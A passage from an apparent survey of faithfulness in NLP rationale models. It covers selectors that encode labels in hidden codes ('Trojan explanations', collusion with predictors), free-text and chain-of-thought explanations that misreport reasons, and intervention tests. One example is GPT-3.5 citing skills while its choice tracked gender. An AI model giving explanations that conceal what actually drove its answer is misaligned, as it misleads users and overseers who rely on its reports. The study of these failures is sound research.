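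REKD keeps the guarantee, which Brinner and Zarrieß gave up, that the predictor (here, the student's) receives only the selected words. However, it is harder to tell why the student selected a word, since it may have done so mainly because the teacher did.

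## How an extracted rationale can fail to explain

The selector reads the whole text, so it can work out the answer first and then choose words that signal that answer to the predictor. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that does this. The guarantee that dropped words cannot reach the predictor still holds, but the rationales explain nothing about how the model reached its answer.

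### An answer hidden in the word count

The model classifies reviews as positive or negative. Building it takes three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the full texts.
2. Build a selector that runs this classifier on each review. It keeps the first word if the classifier answers "positive" and the first two words if it answers "negative".
3. Train a predictor to reproduce the classifier's answer from the kept words.

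This is what happens with two invented reviews:

| Review | Hidden classifier | Rationale | Predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plot is clever and the cast is superb | positive | The | positive |
| The plot is tired and the cast is wooden | negative | The plot | negative |

The predictor only has to count the words it receives to be as accurate as the hidden classifier, which uses the whole review. The guarantee holds, because "clever", "superb", "tired" and "wooden" never reach the predictor. But replacing "clever" and "superb" with "tired" and "wooden" turns the first review into the second and reverses the answer, because these dropped words determine how many other words the selector keeps.

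Most readers would notice that "The" is no reason to call a film good, so Zheng and colleagues describe a second version. Its selector keeps the three most positive words if the hidden classifier outputs "positive" and the three most negative ones if it outputs "negative". If a review praises the plot and criticises the cast, the rationale might be "clever", "sharp" and "funny", which looks like a good reason for a positive label. But the hidden classifier has already weighed the praise against the criticism, and the rationale doesn't show how. A single network could learn to imitate both the classifier and the selection rule, and would then look like any other selector. Zheng and colleagues argue that ordinary joint training could produce such a network without anyone intending it.

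They compare a rationale to the vector that an image classifier computes just before its final layer. This vector also condenses the input, and similar images have similar vectors. But researchers rarely treat it as an explanation, because the network that produces it is opaque. In their view, a rationale from an opaque selector deserves no more trust just because it consists of words.

### Why training can reward a code

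Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, give a mathematical reason to expect such codes. They analysed models whose selector and predictor are trained together, with a penalty that grows with the number of selected features (such as words or pixels). If the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as labels, the best solution selects at most one feature, and its choice of feature encodes the label. With two labels, the selector could keep the first word for "positive" and the second for "negative". Real evidence often takes several words, so selecting it would incur a larger penalty.

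The proof concerns the best possible solution, which training may not find, but in one experiment training came close. Jethani and colleagues used L2X, which trains a selector and predictor jointly, to classify images of handwritten digits from a single pixel per image, and it was right 96.0% of the time. The brightness of one pixel cannot distinguish ten digits, so the selector must have identified the digit and encoded it in the position of the pixel it chose.

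They also proved that joint training favours leaving out features that only determine which other features matter. Their example is a model that predicts whether patients with chest pain will die. Doctors should look at a heart scan if a patient's troponin level is abnormal, which is a sign of heart injury, but a chest X-ray may be more informative if the level is normal. A selector can use the troponin result to choose between the two images and then leave it out, so the rationale contains real evidence but omits a test that mattered for every patient.

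To detect codes, Jethani and colleagues train a separate evaluator on random subsets of features, keeping each feature with probability 0.5 whatever the input. The number and positions of the kept features do not depend on the label, so the evaluator cannot learn a code from them. Given "The" or "The plot", it would do no better than chance. If it does much worse on the selected features than the model's own predictor does, the selection probably contains a code. ROAR would not detect the code, because a model retrained on the selected words could learn it too.

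### Collusion and the leftover words

Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, had already described this problem, which they called degeneration. Training rewards both the selector and the predictor for accurate predictions, so they can do as well with a shared code as with real evidence. For example, the selector could keep only the first word for one label and only the last word for the other. Such a rationale is short and sufficient, but nearly all the evidence is among the dropped words.

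They found a likely case of this when they trained the 2016 design on the appearance of beers, with penalties for rationales of more than three pieces or more than 20% of the words. The model tended to select colours. For a beer with a "huge tan head" and "thick lacing", the rationale was "dark-brown/black color". Most of these reviews begin with the colour, so the selector could use some colours to signal a positive label and others a negative one. This is not conclusive, because drinkers may prefer some colours. But the model's accuracy was only 76.4%, compared with 82.3% for a classifier that read the full reviews, so the colours were at least a poor summary of the reviews.

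Yu and colleagues added a second predictor that receives only the dropped words. The selector then has an extra cost:

penalty = max(0, L_kept − L_dropped + h)

L_kept and L_dropped are the losses of the two predictors, and h is the gap the designer wants between them. Suppose h is 0.5 and the selector uses a code. L_kept is 0.2, and L_dropped is only 0.3 because the second predictor can use the evidence left behind, so the penalty is 0.4. If the selector keeps the evidence instead, the second predictor can only guess between two labels, so L_dropped rises to about 0.69 and the penalty falls to about 0.01.

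They also tried giving the selector a label that an ordinary classifier had predicted from the full text. This makes accurate predictions easier, but also makes it easier for the selector to encode that label in its choice of words. The table shows the results on sentences about appearance, with rationales averaging eight words. A classifier given all the words was right 87.1% of the time.

| Model | Accuracy from kept words | Accuracy from dropped words |
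|---|---|---|
| 2016 design | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| 2016 design, second predictor | 82.9% | 73.2% |
| Selector given a label | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| Selector given a label, second predictor | 85.3% | 73.6% |

The selector with a label but no second predictor left nearly all the evidence out of its rationales, as one would expect if they were a code. Adding the second predictor largely corrected this but lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. The dropped words still predicted the label far better than chance, so even the corrected rationales were incomplete.

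Zheng and colleagues object that a selector can satisfy the second predictor and still use a code. In the first invented review, it could keep "The", "clever" and "superb", and in the second "The", "plot", "tired" and "wooden". The dropped words contain no evidence, so the selector incurs no penalty. The predictor that reads the kept words could still ignore the adjectives and check only whether "plot" is there, in which case the extra words would make the rationale more convincing but no more faithful.

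### Predicting the answer from the mask

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, call such rationales "Trojan explanations" because they carry information in a way their readers would not expect. The information can be encoded in the mask itself, in details such as commas and capital letters, or in the absence of evidence. For example, a selector could signal one label by leaving out everything that points to the others.

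To look for codes in trained models, they gave a new classifier only the mask, which records the positions of the kept words but not the words themselves. The classifier then had to guess the model's prediction. These are its accuracies on four of the six datasets:

| Task | Chance | 2016 design | Smooth masks | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of single sentences | 50.0% | 59.7% | 62.8% | 52.2% |
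| Topic of news articles | 25.0% | 41.4% | 42.4% | 35.4% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 50.0% | 69.1% | – | 54.2% |
| Sentiment of product reviews | 50.0% | 60.8% | – | 58.4% |

The masks contain information about the predictions, but Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that this does not prove that the predictors use it. A selector that picks words only for their meaning could also produce informative masks, for instance if reviewers tend to put their complaints at the end. FRESH, which trains its two classifiers separately, came closest to chance on these four tasks. This would make sense if joint training leads selectors to encode predictions in their masks, but FRESH did not come closest on the other two datasets.

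Jacovi and Goldberg also describe a failure that needs no code, which they call a dominant selector. Their invented review reads, "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose that in the training data "Iran" is a stronger sign of a negative review than "disappointed", which also occurs in phrases such as "not disappointed". Suppose also that the selector has learned to imitate human rationales, which avoid giving a country as a reason. The selector can then choose "negative" because of "Iran" but pass "disappointed" to the predictor. The predictor does use that word, but replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would make the answer positive. A reader of the rationale would think the model had misinterpreted a mild complaint, when in fact it was biased against a country.

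### Before or after the prediction

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that selection should come after prediction. In the procedure they propose, the predictor first answers from the full text. The selector then looks for words that support the answer, and a program checks that the predictor gives the same answer from those words alone. Because the answer comes first, a code in the rationale cannot determine it, and the model loses no accuracy. The rationale also supports a weaker claim, that its words are enough for the answer, not that they are the only words the predictor received.

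Many sets of words would pass this check, so Jacovi and Goldberg suggest asking why the model chose one label rather than another. In one example, a classifier labeled a news report about a fault in Siemens phones as science and technology, although the correct label was business. Without the headline, the classifier answered "business". Adding back any one of the headline words "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" reversed the answer, so a developer would know to investigate those words.

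Zheng and colleagues argue that a selector should first collect the evidence for every label without favouring any, and the predictor should then weigh it. They also object that the check runs the predictor on texts with missing words, where its answers may be arbitrary. Jacovi and Goldberg had partly dealt with this by including randomly masked texts in the predictor's training. They object to selecting first because nobody can rule out a hidden decision in a selector that has learned from the task's labels, and no existing model had a selector without access to those labels.

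Both sides blame the opaque selector, but selecting the rationale after the prediction does not solve the case of the Iranian film. A predictor that reads the whole review could answer "negative" because of the word "Iran". If it also answers "negative" when given only "disappointed", the rationale passes the check. "Disappointed" does support the answer, but the reader would still not learn that "Iran" led to it. Selecting the rationale first does not solve the problem either, unless someone can show that the selector is impartial, which requires understanding how it chooses.

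### Small edits, different rationales

Zheng and colleagues tested how well people can understand a selector. If its choices follow an understandable rule, replacing a word with a synonym should rarely change them. They trained two models to sort sentences from film reviews into five grades of sentiment. The first used the smooth masks that Bastings and colleagues had introduced. It selected 24.9% of the words and was right 47.3% of the time. The second used the sampled masks of the 2016 design, selected 23.1% of the words and was right 43.3% of the time.

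A program then replaced one noun, verb or adjective at a time, such as "piece" with "slice" in "piece of action moviemaking". Like NLIZE, it took synonyms from WordNet, but it accepted only those that BERT also proposed for that position. This filter excludes many unnatural sentences. Five graduate students checked 100 of the replacements. They judged that 91 left the sentiment unchanged, and that the original rationale would still support the prediction in all 91.

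The table covers only replacements after which the model's prediction stayed the same.

| | Smooth masks | Sampled masks |
|---|---|---|
| Replacements that changed the rationale | 33.5% | 22.6% |
| Replacements that changed it by two words or more | 8.0% | 1.2% |
| Share of the changes that affected the replaced word itself | 29.6% | 78.3% |

With sampled masks, most changes were easy to understand because the selector treated the new word differently from the old one, but with smooth masks, more than 70% of the changes affected other words, often five or more words away. The changes were spread over many sentences, so a few odd examples cannot account for them.

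These results show that the selectors are hard to predict, but they don't show that the selectors use codes. Most of the altered rationales gained or lost a single word. The comparison may also exaggerate the instability of the smooth masks, because Zheng and colleagues counted any word with a mask value above zero as selected. A rise from 0 to 0.01 therefore counts as much as a rise from 0 to 1, even though the smaller rise barely changes the predictor's input.

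In a user study, graduate students who knew machine learning looked at ten examples of how a rationale had changed or stayed the same after a replacement. They then had to pick the real pair of rationales from two options for each of 20 new examples. They got 45 of 80 answers right. Guessing would get 40 right on average, with a standard error of about 4.5, so the result is compatible with chance. People might do better with more practice than ten examples, but users of a rationale model would normally get no training.

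### How useless words become informative

Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) show in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* that a code can begin with words chosen at random. They trained a selector whose only objective was to keep about a tenth of each beer review, then trained a predictor to judge the beer's aroma from these fragments. The predictor was right on about 95% of the training reviews. Another predictor, trained on full reviews, was right only about 58% of the time when given the same fragments. They conclude that the fragments contained little real evidence and that the first predictor had learned from meaningless patterns.

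The 58% figure may understate how much evidence the selected words contain, because the second predictor was not trained on incomplete texts. But the first predictor also did poorly on new reviews, which supports the paper's conclusion. It had probably memorised accidental features of the training fragments. In joint training, if the predictor succeeds with useless words, training does not push the selector to choose better ones.

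Selection can also make a useless word informative. Almost every review contains a full stop, so a full stop says nothing about the label. Suppose there are 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, and that early in training the selector happens to keep a full stop in 60 of the positive ones and 40 of the negative ones. Among the rationales with a full stop, 60% now come from positive reviews:

P(positive | full stop in the review) = 0.5

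P(positive | full stop in the rationale) = 60 / (60 + 40) = 0.6

The predictor learns to treat a full stop as weak evidence for "positive". This rewards the selector for keeping full stops in reviews it can identify as positive. If the numbers shift to 80 and 20, the probability rises to 0.8, and the predictor relies on full stops even more. Cleaning the dataset would not help, because the correlation is not in the dataset. In one review that Liu and colleagues picked as an illustration, the 2016 design's whole rationale for a positive label was a full stop.

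Their remedy adds an attacker, a second selector trained to make the predictor wrong. For each review, it selects words that will lead the predictor to give the opposite label. If the predictor treats a full stop as positive, the attacker can cause an error by keeping just a full stop from a negative review. If the predictor relies on real praise, a negative review will often contain none for the attacker to select. The predictor is then also trained on the attacker's words, with a target probability of 0.5 for each label. Once the predictor gives a probability of 0.5 for a full stop, keeping one no longer helps the first selector. Training alternates between improving the attacker and improving the other two networks.

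Many negative reviews do contain some praise, and the attacker can find that as well. Training then pushes the predictor to be unsure about real evidence. Liu and colleagues show that the damage is limited if praise is at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones. Suppose that a phrase occurs in a share a of positive reviews, where the target is 1, and in a share b of negative reviews, where the attacker finds it and the target is 0.5. The predictor will settle near the average:

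(a × 1 + b × 0.5) / (a + b)

This is 0.75 when a and b are equal, and 0.9 when a is 0.8 and b is 0.2.

*A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) had used a similar idea. One selector picks evidence for a label from texts that have that label, and a second is trained to pick matching words from texts that don't. A comma or full stop is easy to match, so the first selector does better with words that are rare in the other texts. The paper's proof that this works assumes that words occur independently, which is not true of real sentences.

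Liu and colleagues measured how well the selected words matched the words people had marked. The table gives F1 scores for the 2016 design without and with the attacker.

| Aspect and share of words selected | Without attacker | With attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Beer appearance, 10% | 48.8 | 57.8 |
| Beer aroma, 10% | 63.7 | 66.6 |
| Beer palate, 10% | 58.7 | 62.0 |
| Hotel location, 10% | 47.1 | 51.7 |
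| Hotel service, 10% | 33.5 | 47.1 |
| Hotel cleanliness, 10% | 31.6 | 36.4 |

The scores also improved at 20% and 30% on all three beer aspects, by between 0.9 and 7.6 points. Each text experiment used a single random starting point, so the small gains are uncertain, but scores were higher with the attacker in every comparison. Accuracy for hotel service fell only slightly when the attacker was added, from 97.5% to 97.0%.

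Agreement with people measures plausibility. An attacker's success rate at reversing the prediction is more direct evidence. The attacker succeeded very often against the ordinary 2016 design, but only around 50% of the time after the new training, about what random answers would give. This shows that the predictor no longer relied on patterns this attacker could find, though a different attacker might find others.

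### The repairs and the constructed cases

Each of these repairs should prevent the word-count code. Yu and colleagues' second predictor would receive "clever" and "superb" among the dropped words. The attacker could get the answer "positive" by keeping one word of a negative review. A predictor trained only on random subsets, as Jethani and colleagues recommend, would not learn to associate the number of words with a label.

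If the selector adds the adjectives to its code, the second predictor no longer helps. The attacker should still work, because it can keep "The" from a negative review and leave out "plot". Training the predictor on random subsets should also work, because a predictor that never trains on the selector's choices can't learn the code.

In the Iranian film example, by contrast, "disappointed" is real evidence, so there is no code for an attacker to find. The second predictor would predict well from the dropped word "Iran", which would push the selector to include it. But this pressure competes with the limit on length and with any training to imitate human rationales. In the beer experiments, much of the evidence remained in the dropped words.

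None of the repairs shows how a selector weighs praise against criticism in a mixed review. If it passes on only the praise, every selected word supports the answer and the predictor uses the words as a reader would expect, but the selector has already determined the answer. Editing the dropped words and rerunning the whole model, including the selector, can test for this. If removing the criticism never changes the answer, the criticism probably didn't affect the selection. If replacing a dropped "Iran" with "Hawaii" reverses the answer, "Iran" mattered even though the predictor never received it.

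## Writing a rationale in free text

Suppose a selector extracts the words "woman", "person", "mountain" and "outdoors". A reader cannot tell from these words whether the model has learned that a woman is a person or that a person is a woman, or even which words it paired. Camburu and colleagues used this example to argue for explanations in full sentences, and built e-SNLI so that models could learn to write them.

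### Two systems trained on e-SNLI

The dataset has one explanation for each training pair in SNLI and three for each validation and test pair, written by 6,325 crowd workers. Workers were supposed to write sentences that make sense on their own, such as "Anyone can knit, not just women." Many instead filled in a template, such as "Just because [entire premise] doesn't mean [entire hypothesis]." A program detected these cases, and workers rewrote 11% of the explanations. In the final version, the error rate was 9.6% overall and 19.6% for entailment, where the hypothesis often repeats part of the premise and leaves little to explain.

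Camburu and colleagues trained two systems on these explanations. One predicts the label from the premise and hypothesis, then writes an explanation for that label. The other writes an explanation first, and a separate network predicts the label from the explanation alone.

| System | Correct labels | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 84.0% | – |
| Predict, then explain | 84.0% | 34.7% |
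| Explain, then predict | 81.7% | 64.3% |

The last column gives the percentage of correct explanations, with partial credit, for the pairs that the system labeled correctly among the first 100 in the test set. The system that explained first was about two points less accurate than the one that labeled first, but its share of correct explanations was nearly twice as high. The order was not the only difference, because Camburu and colleagues tuned the label-first system for label accuracy and the explain-first system for its explanations, and only the latter used attention. Without attention, 49.8% of its explanations were correct, so attention accounts for about half of the gap.

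### What can influence what

The arrangement matters more for faithfulness than one would guess from these scores, because it determines whether the rationale can affect the answer at all. In the earlier pair about the man inspecting a uniform, the hypothesis is "The man is sleeping" and the rationale is "A man who is inspecting a uniform is awake."

| Arrangement | The label can depend on | The rationale can depend on |
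|---|---|---|
| Predict, then explain | the pair | the pair and the label |
| Explain, then predict from the rationale alone | the rationale | the pair |
| Explain, then predict from both | the pair and the rationale | the pair |

Suppose someone replaces the rationale with "A man can inspect a uniform in his sleep." If the model predicts first, the label is still "contradiction", because the model has already written it. If the predictor receives only the rationale, the label will probably change. If the predictor also receives the pair, the label could change, but the predictor could also use only the pair.

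Sun lists joint output, in which one model produces both the label and the rationale, as a separate arrangement. With x for the pair, ŷ for the label and z for the rationale, such a model defines a probability p(ŷ, z | x). A language model writes one token after another, however, so it has to compute this probability in one of two ways:

label first: p(ŷ | x) × p(z | x, ŷ)

rationale first: p(z | x) × p(ŷ | x, z)

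For a single prediction, joint output therefore has the same dependencies as one of the arrangements in the table. It differs in training because the label and the rationale share the same weights, so learning to write explanations can change which labels the model predicts, even if no explanation can change its own label.

A rationale can affect the answer only if the model writes it first, but even then its meaning may not matter. Kumar and Talukdar (2020) point out in *NILE* that a network has to work out the label before it can write an explanation for it, and that the wording then gives the label away. In e-SNLI, explanations of contradictions often say that one cannot do two things simultaneously, and explanations of entailment often say that one thing implies another. Camburu and colleagues' second network predicted the label from a human explanation with 96.8% accuracy, but it might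 answer "contradiction" just as readily for a false explanation such as "One cannot inspect a uniform and own a hat simultaneously." The form of the sentence would then encode the label, much as the number of words does in the codes that selectors can learn.

Hiding the input from the predictor also has a drawback, because a good explanation may not contain enough information to answer the question. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) gives the example "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." This explains why people eating a hamburger with friends are trying to have fun, but a predictor that never receives the question has to infer what the sentence is supposed to answer. On the commonsense dataset this example comes from, a network answered 84.8% of questions correctly from the human explanations alone and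 90.4% when it also received the questions. On a harder version of the dataset, the figures were 68.6% and 80.8%. For e-SNLI, where workers had to write self-contained sentences, the gap was only one point.

### Tying the explanation to the prediction

Two early systems tried to connect explanations and predictions more closely. Liu, Yin and Wang (2018), in *Towards Explainable NLP*, worked with product reviews from the website PCMag, where each long review comes with a rating and three short comments, one positive, one negative and one neutral. Their generative explanation framework condenses the review into a vector, from which one part of the network predicts the rating and another writes the three comments. On its own, this would allow the comments to contradict the rating. Liu and colleagues therefore trained a separate classifier to predict ratings from human comments, and used it to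 compute an "explanation factor":

EF = |p_generated − p_human| + |p_generated − p_review|

Each p is a probability for the correct rating. The classifier computes p_generated from the generated comments and p_human from the human ones, while the main network computes p_review from the review. Training multiplies the ordinary loss by 1 + EF. Suppose p_human is 0.8 and p_review is 0.7. If the generated comments fit a worse product and p_generated is 0.3, EF is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, and the loss nearly doubles. If p_generated is 0.7, EF is 0.1.

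The framework raised accuracy on the ratings from 42.6% to 43.7%. When crowd workers compared its comments with those of the same network without the explanation factor, they preferred the framework's in 51% of comparisons and the other network's in 42%. But the factor rewards only agreement between the comments and the rating. After training, the network computes the rating from the review's vector, and the comments cannot affect the rating. The comments can also be wrong about the product. For one monitor, they listed "very affordable" as an advantage, while the human reviewer had listed "expensive" as a drawback.

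NILE makes the prediction depend on explanations more directly. Kumar and Talukdar trained three versions of GPT-2, each on the explanations for one label. For the man inspecting the uniform, the three might write:

- entailment: "Inspecting a uniform implies sleeping."
- neutral: "Not every man who inspects a uniform is sleeping."
- contradiction: "One cannot inspect a uniform while sleeping."

Another network scores each explanation together with the premise and hypothesis. The system predicts the label with the highest score and gives that label's explanation as the rationale. Every label gets an explanation, so the form of the sentences no longer reveals the answer.

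The scoring network could still use an explanation's form to identify which label it argues for, then classify the pair without using what the explanation says. To check for this, Kumar and Talukdar replaced each explanation with one for the same label from a different pair. Accuracy fell only from 91.6% to 88.1%, so the network had largely not used the content. They then added training examples in which the right explanation had to score higher than explanations borrowed from other pairs. The new version was 91.3% accurate with each pair's own explanations and 35.3% with borrowed ones, close to chance for three labels.

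This is progress, although the added examples trained the network for almost exactly this check. The network may also still work out the label from the pair and use the explanation only to confirm that it is about the same pair. NILE was slightly less accurate, getting 90.7% of SNLI test labels right, compared with 91.5% for a classifier that chose the label first and then displayed the matching explanation.

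### Explanations on request

*WT5?!* (Narang, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) trains a model to explain its predictions without a special architecture. The model, WT5, builds on T5, a transformer that handles every task by turning one text into another. If the input begins with "explain", WT5 learns to write the label followed by an explanation, such as "negative explanation: the acting was terrible". Otherwise, it writes only the label. The training data can therefore mix examples with and without explanations. On e-SNLI, training with 100 explanations produced text that resembled human explanations more closely than any earlier system's had.

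The largest WT5 model, trained on all the e-SNLI explanations, got 92.3% of the labels right. Crowd workers judged that 90% of its explanations supported the label, compared with 78% of the human-written ones. But WT5 writes the label first, so its explanations cannot have influenced the label. Narang and colleagues warn that the model could be making up a reasonable-sounding explanation.

Larger models soon needed only a few example explanations in the prompt, rather than 100. According to *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (2021), GPT-3's explanations were competitive with human-written ones for 36.4% of e-SNLI pairs when the prompt contained crowd workers' explanations. When the researchers wrote better examples themselves, people rated GPT-3's explanations at least as good more than half of the time.

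Prompting also makes it easy to change the order. Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, gave several models 32 solved e-SNLI pairs and compared the accuracy of their labels. Two of the models were InstructGPT and a successor, text-davinci-002:

| Model | No explanations | Explain, then predict | Predict, then explain |
|---|---|---|---|
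| InstructGPT | 56.8% | 41.8% | 59.4% |
| text-davinci-002 | 69.1% | 75.6% | 69.4% |

Explaining first made one model much worse and the other better, which fits the point that a rationale can affect the answer only if it comes first. Ye and Durrett also read the explanations that InstructGPT wrote after its e-SNLI labels. The explanation supported the label in 98.8% of cases, but only 62.0% of the labels were right, so the explanations evidently supported wrong labels at about the same rate as right ones.

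### What the training rewards

A model that learns from human explanations minimises a loss of the form

L = α × L_label + (1 − α) × L_explanation, with L_explanation = −Σₜ log p(hₜ | h₁, …, hₜ₋₁, x)

where h₁, h₂ and so on are the words that a person wrote for the pair x, and α sets the balance between the two tasks. (A model that predicts first also receives the label.) The first term compares the predicted label with the correct one, and the second compares the text with the person's. Neither contains anything about how the network arrived at its label.

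Suppose a network labels "The man is sleeping" a contradiction only because of the word "sleeping". An accurate rationale would be "The hypothesis contains the word 'sleeping'", but the annotator wrote "A man who is inspecting a uniform is awake." If the network gives the accurate sentence a probability of 0.99, at most 0.01 is left for the annotator's, and the loss is at least 4.6. If it gives the annotator's sentence a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69. Training therefore pushes the network to prefer the annotator's plausible sentence over the accurate one.

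The same loss rewards a model for copying bad explanations. Narang and colleagues found a question in the commonsense dataset whose answer was "cooties" and whose human explanation read "american horror comedy film directed". Automatic scores are also a poor measure of whether an explanation is correct. Camburu and colleagues' predict-then-explain system had a BLEU score of 22.4 out of 100, and the annotators' explanations scored 22.5 when compared with each other. Yet nearly two thirds of the system's explanations were wrong, so the researchers relied on human judgement instead.

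Training on explanations could still improve faithfulness indirectly, if a network learns both tasks most easily by using the same evidence for each. Wiegreffe and colleagues found signs of this in a version of T5, whose labels and rationales responded similarly to noise and depended on similar input words. Like other forms of consistency, this agreement does not prove faithfulness.

### Explanations that contradict each other

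A model that learns to produce convincing sentences one at a time may produce sentences that cannot all be true. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, looked for such cases in the 2018 system that explains first. For the premise "A guy in a red jacket is snowboarding in midair", they found these two answers:

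| Hypothesis | Predicted label | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A guy is outside in the snow. | entailment | Snowboarding is done outside. |
| The guy is outside. | contradiction | Snowboarding is not done outside. |

The researchers used a program to search for contradictory explanations. It took an explanation the system had written and turned it into a contradictory one, for instance by removing "not" or by replacing one label's usual template with another's. A second network, trained to work backwards from explanations to hypotheses, then wrote a hypothesis that might lead the system to produce the contradictory explanation. Starting from 9,824 test pairs, the search found 540 distinct pairs of contradictory explanations, of which an estimated 443 involved realistic hypotheses. The researchers also tried to find contradictions by reading through examples, without success.

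Camburu and colleagues caution that a contradiction does not prove either explanation unfaithful. The model may have reasoned badly on one of the inputs and reported that reasoning accurately. This is quite possible in the snowboarding case, because the system predicts the label from the explanation alone. The sentence "Snowboarding is not done outside" led to the label "contradiction", though perhaps only because it contains "not". Why the first network wrote that sentence remains unexplained.

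### Reasoning, summaries and later justifications

Users of current models may see three kinds of text that look like a reason for an answer. One is the chain of thought that the model writes before answering. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the documentation for models including Claude Fable 5.2, describes how Claude works through a problem in its own words and draws on that text for the answer. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes the same order for GPT-5.5, which may write from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens before it answers. In this arrangement, the model explains first and then predicts from all the text so far, so the reasoning can affect the answer but need not contain everything that did. Sun notes that researchers introduced chain of thought mainly to improve performance, not to explain answers.

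Users of commercial models rarely see a model's raw chain of thought. In 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, but the Claude 4 models returned a summary, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*. Anthropic now never returns the raw text, and many of its models also omit the summary unless the user asks for it. OpenAI also offers only a summary for its hosted models, but its open-weight gpt-oss models write the raw chain of thought to a separate channel, as OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains.

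The summary is a different kind of explanation from the reasoning. At Anthropic, another model writes the summary and the answering model never receives it, so it cannot influence the answer. The summary can also misreport the reasoning, which was already an incomplete account. How informative it is depends on the question. In Anthropic's example, the summary for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 lists three divisions that anyone can check. In OpenAI's example, which asks for the capital of France, the summary calls the answer a well-known fact and mostly discusses how brief the reply should be.

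A user can also ask for a justification after the answer. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) does this with models that process images. The first prompt allows only the answer, and the second asks why the model gave it and which objects were relevant. In this predict-then-explain order, the justification can't affect the answer. The model may also no longer have access to its earlier reasoning. In the conversation that OpenAI's guide illustrates, the system discards the reasoning tokens after each step and keeps only the visible text. A model that is then asked "Why?" has to work out a reason from the question and its answer, much as another reader would.

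Asking a model for its explanation before its answer can change the answer. *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (2026) found this effect in two vision-language models, Qwen-VL and LLaVA. Training on explanations made their answers more consistent between the two orders but did not remove the effect. An explanation obtained by reversing the order may therefore explain a different prediction from the one the user wanted to understand.

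## Testing free-text rationales by intervention

A free-text rationale usually implies that some parts of the input mattered to the answer and others did not. Researchers can check this by changing part of the input, running the model again and seeing whether the rationale accounts for the effect on the answer.

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse: an intelligent, compassionate 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman who enjoyed helping people and solved problems well. In 100 runs, the model chose the woman 74% of the time, and its explanations mostly cited the candidates' skills, traits and ages. When the researchers swapped the two genders, the model chose the 54-year-old, now the woman, 70% of the time. Its choices should not have changed if skills, traits and ages were its reasons. No explanation in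 either version mentioned gender.

### Inserting a word that changes the answer

*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) automates this kind of check. A program searches for words that change the model's answer when inserted into the input. The insertion is then part of the reason for the new answer, so the new explanation should mention it. In one NLI pair, the premise describes a man in a black suit playing in a symphony orchestra, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit". The model answered neutral. When the program changed the hypothesis to "A tall person in a blue suit", the model answered contradiction and explained, "A man is not a tall person." This explanation fails the test because it doesn't mention the colour.

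The models were versions of T5 that had learned from human explanations. The program tried inserting random adjectives and adverbs, and words from a network trained to change the answer. On e-SNLI, it changed the answer for 61% to 67% of the test pairs, depending on the model, and in about half of these the explanation did not mention the inserted words. On two commonsense datasets, the explanations did not mention them in 74% to 88% of the cases where the answer changed.

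Atanasova and colleagues stress that their results do not estimate how often explanations are unfaithful overall. The program searches for inputs on which the model is fragile, and a longer search could find more failures. The test also examines the explanation of the edited input, and Matton and colleagues object that this explanation may not reflect how faithful the model is on the original input. An inserted word can also act indirectly. For example, "blue" might have made the model give more weight to "tall", in which case its explanation would be incomplete but not invented.

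The same paper also tests in the opposite direction, by building a new input from the explanation. A model labeled one pair neutral and generated the explanation "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." A program turned this into the premise "People are talking" and the hypothesis "They are having a chat". The model should have predicted neutral again, but it predicted entailment. The test found this kind of inconsistency for 8% to 10% of all e-SNLI pairs. However, the program could build an input for only 39% to 45% of the pairs, because it needed explanations that followed a known template.

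### Yes-or-no scores and correlations

A model could pass the insertion test by copying its whole input into every explanation, since the copy would always contain the inserted word. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, pointed this out, along with another weakness. An insertion that raises a label's probability from 49% to 51% can count as decisive, while one that raises it from 1% to 49% may not count at all. They therefore measured the size of each insertion's effect as

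effect = ½ Σ |p_after(y) − p_before(y)|

where the sum runs over the labels y. The score is the correlation, over many insertions, between the effect and whether the explanation mentions the word (1 if it does, 0 if not). Copying everything no longer helps, because the explanation then mentions every word regardless of its effect.

The two scores can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. These are the results for the largest Llama 2 model, which gave its answer before its explanation:

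| Dataset | Explanations that left out a decisive word | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 29.3% | 0.41 |
| ECQA (commonsense questions) | 24.1% | 0.08 |
| ComVE (sentences that violate common sense) | 70.0% | 0.17 |

ECQA looks best on the yes-or-no test and worst on the correlation. Its explanations tended to be long and repeat much of the question, so they mentioned words that had little effect on the prediction almost as often as words that changed it.

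An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose a program makes 1,000 insertions, 100 of which change the answer, and compares three styles of explanation. For simplicity, the correlation uses only whether the answer changed, not by how much.

| Style | Mentions decisive words | Mentions other words | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies most of the input | 90% | 90% | 0.00 |
| Detailed | 90% | 30% | 0.38 |
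| Brief | 40% | 5% | 0.38 |

The brief explanations mention 40 of the 100 decisive words and 45 of the 900 others, so the correlation is

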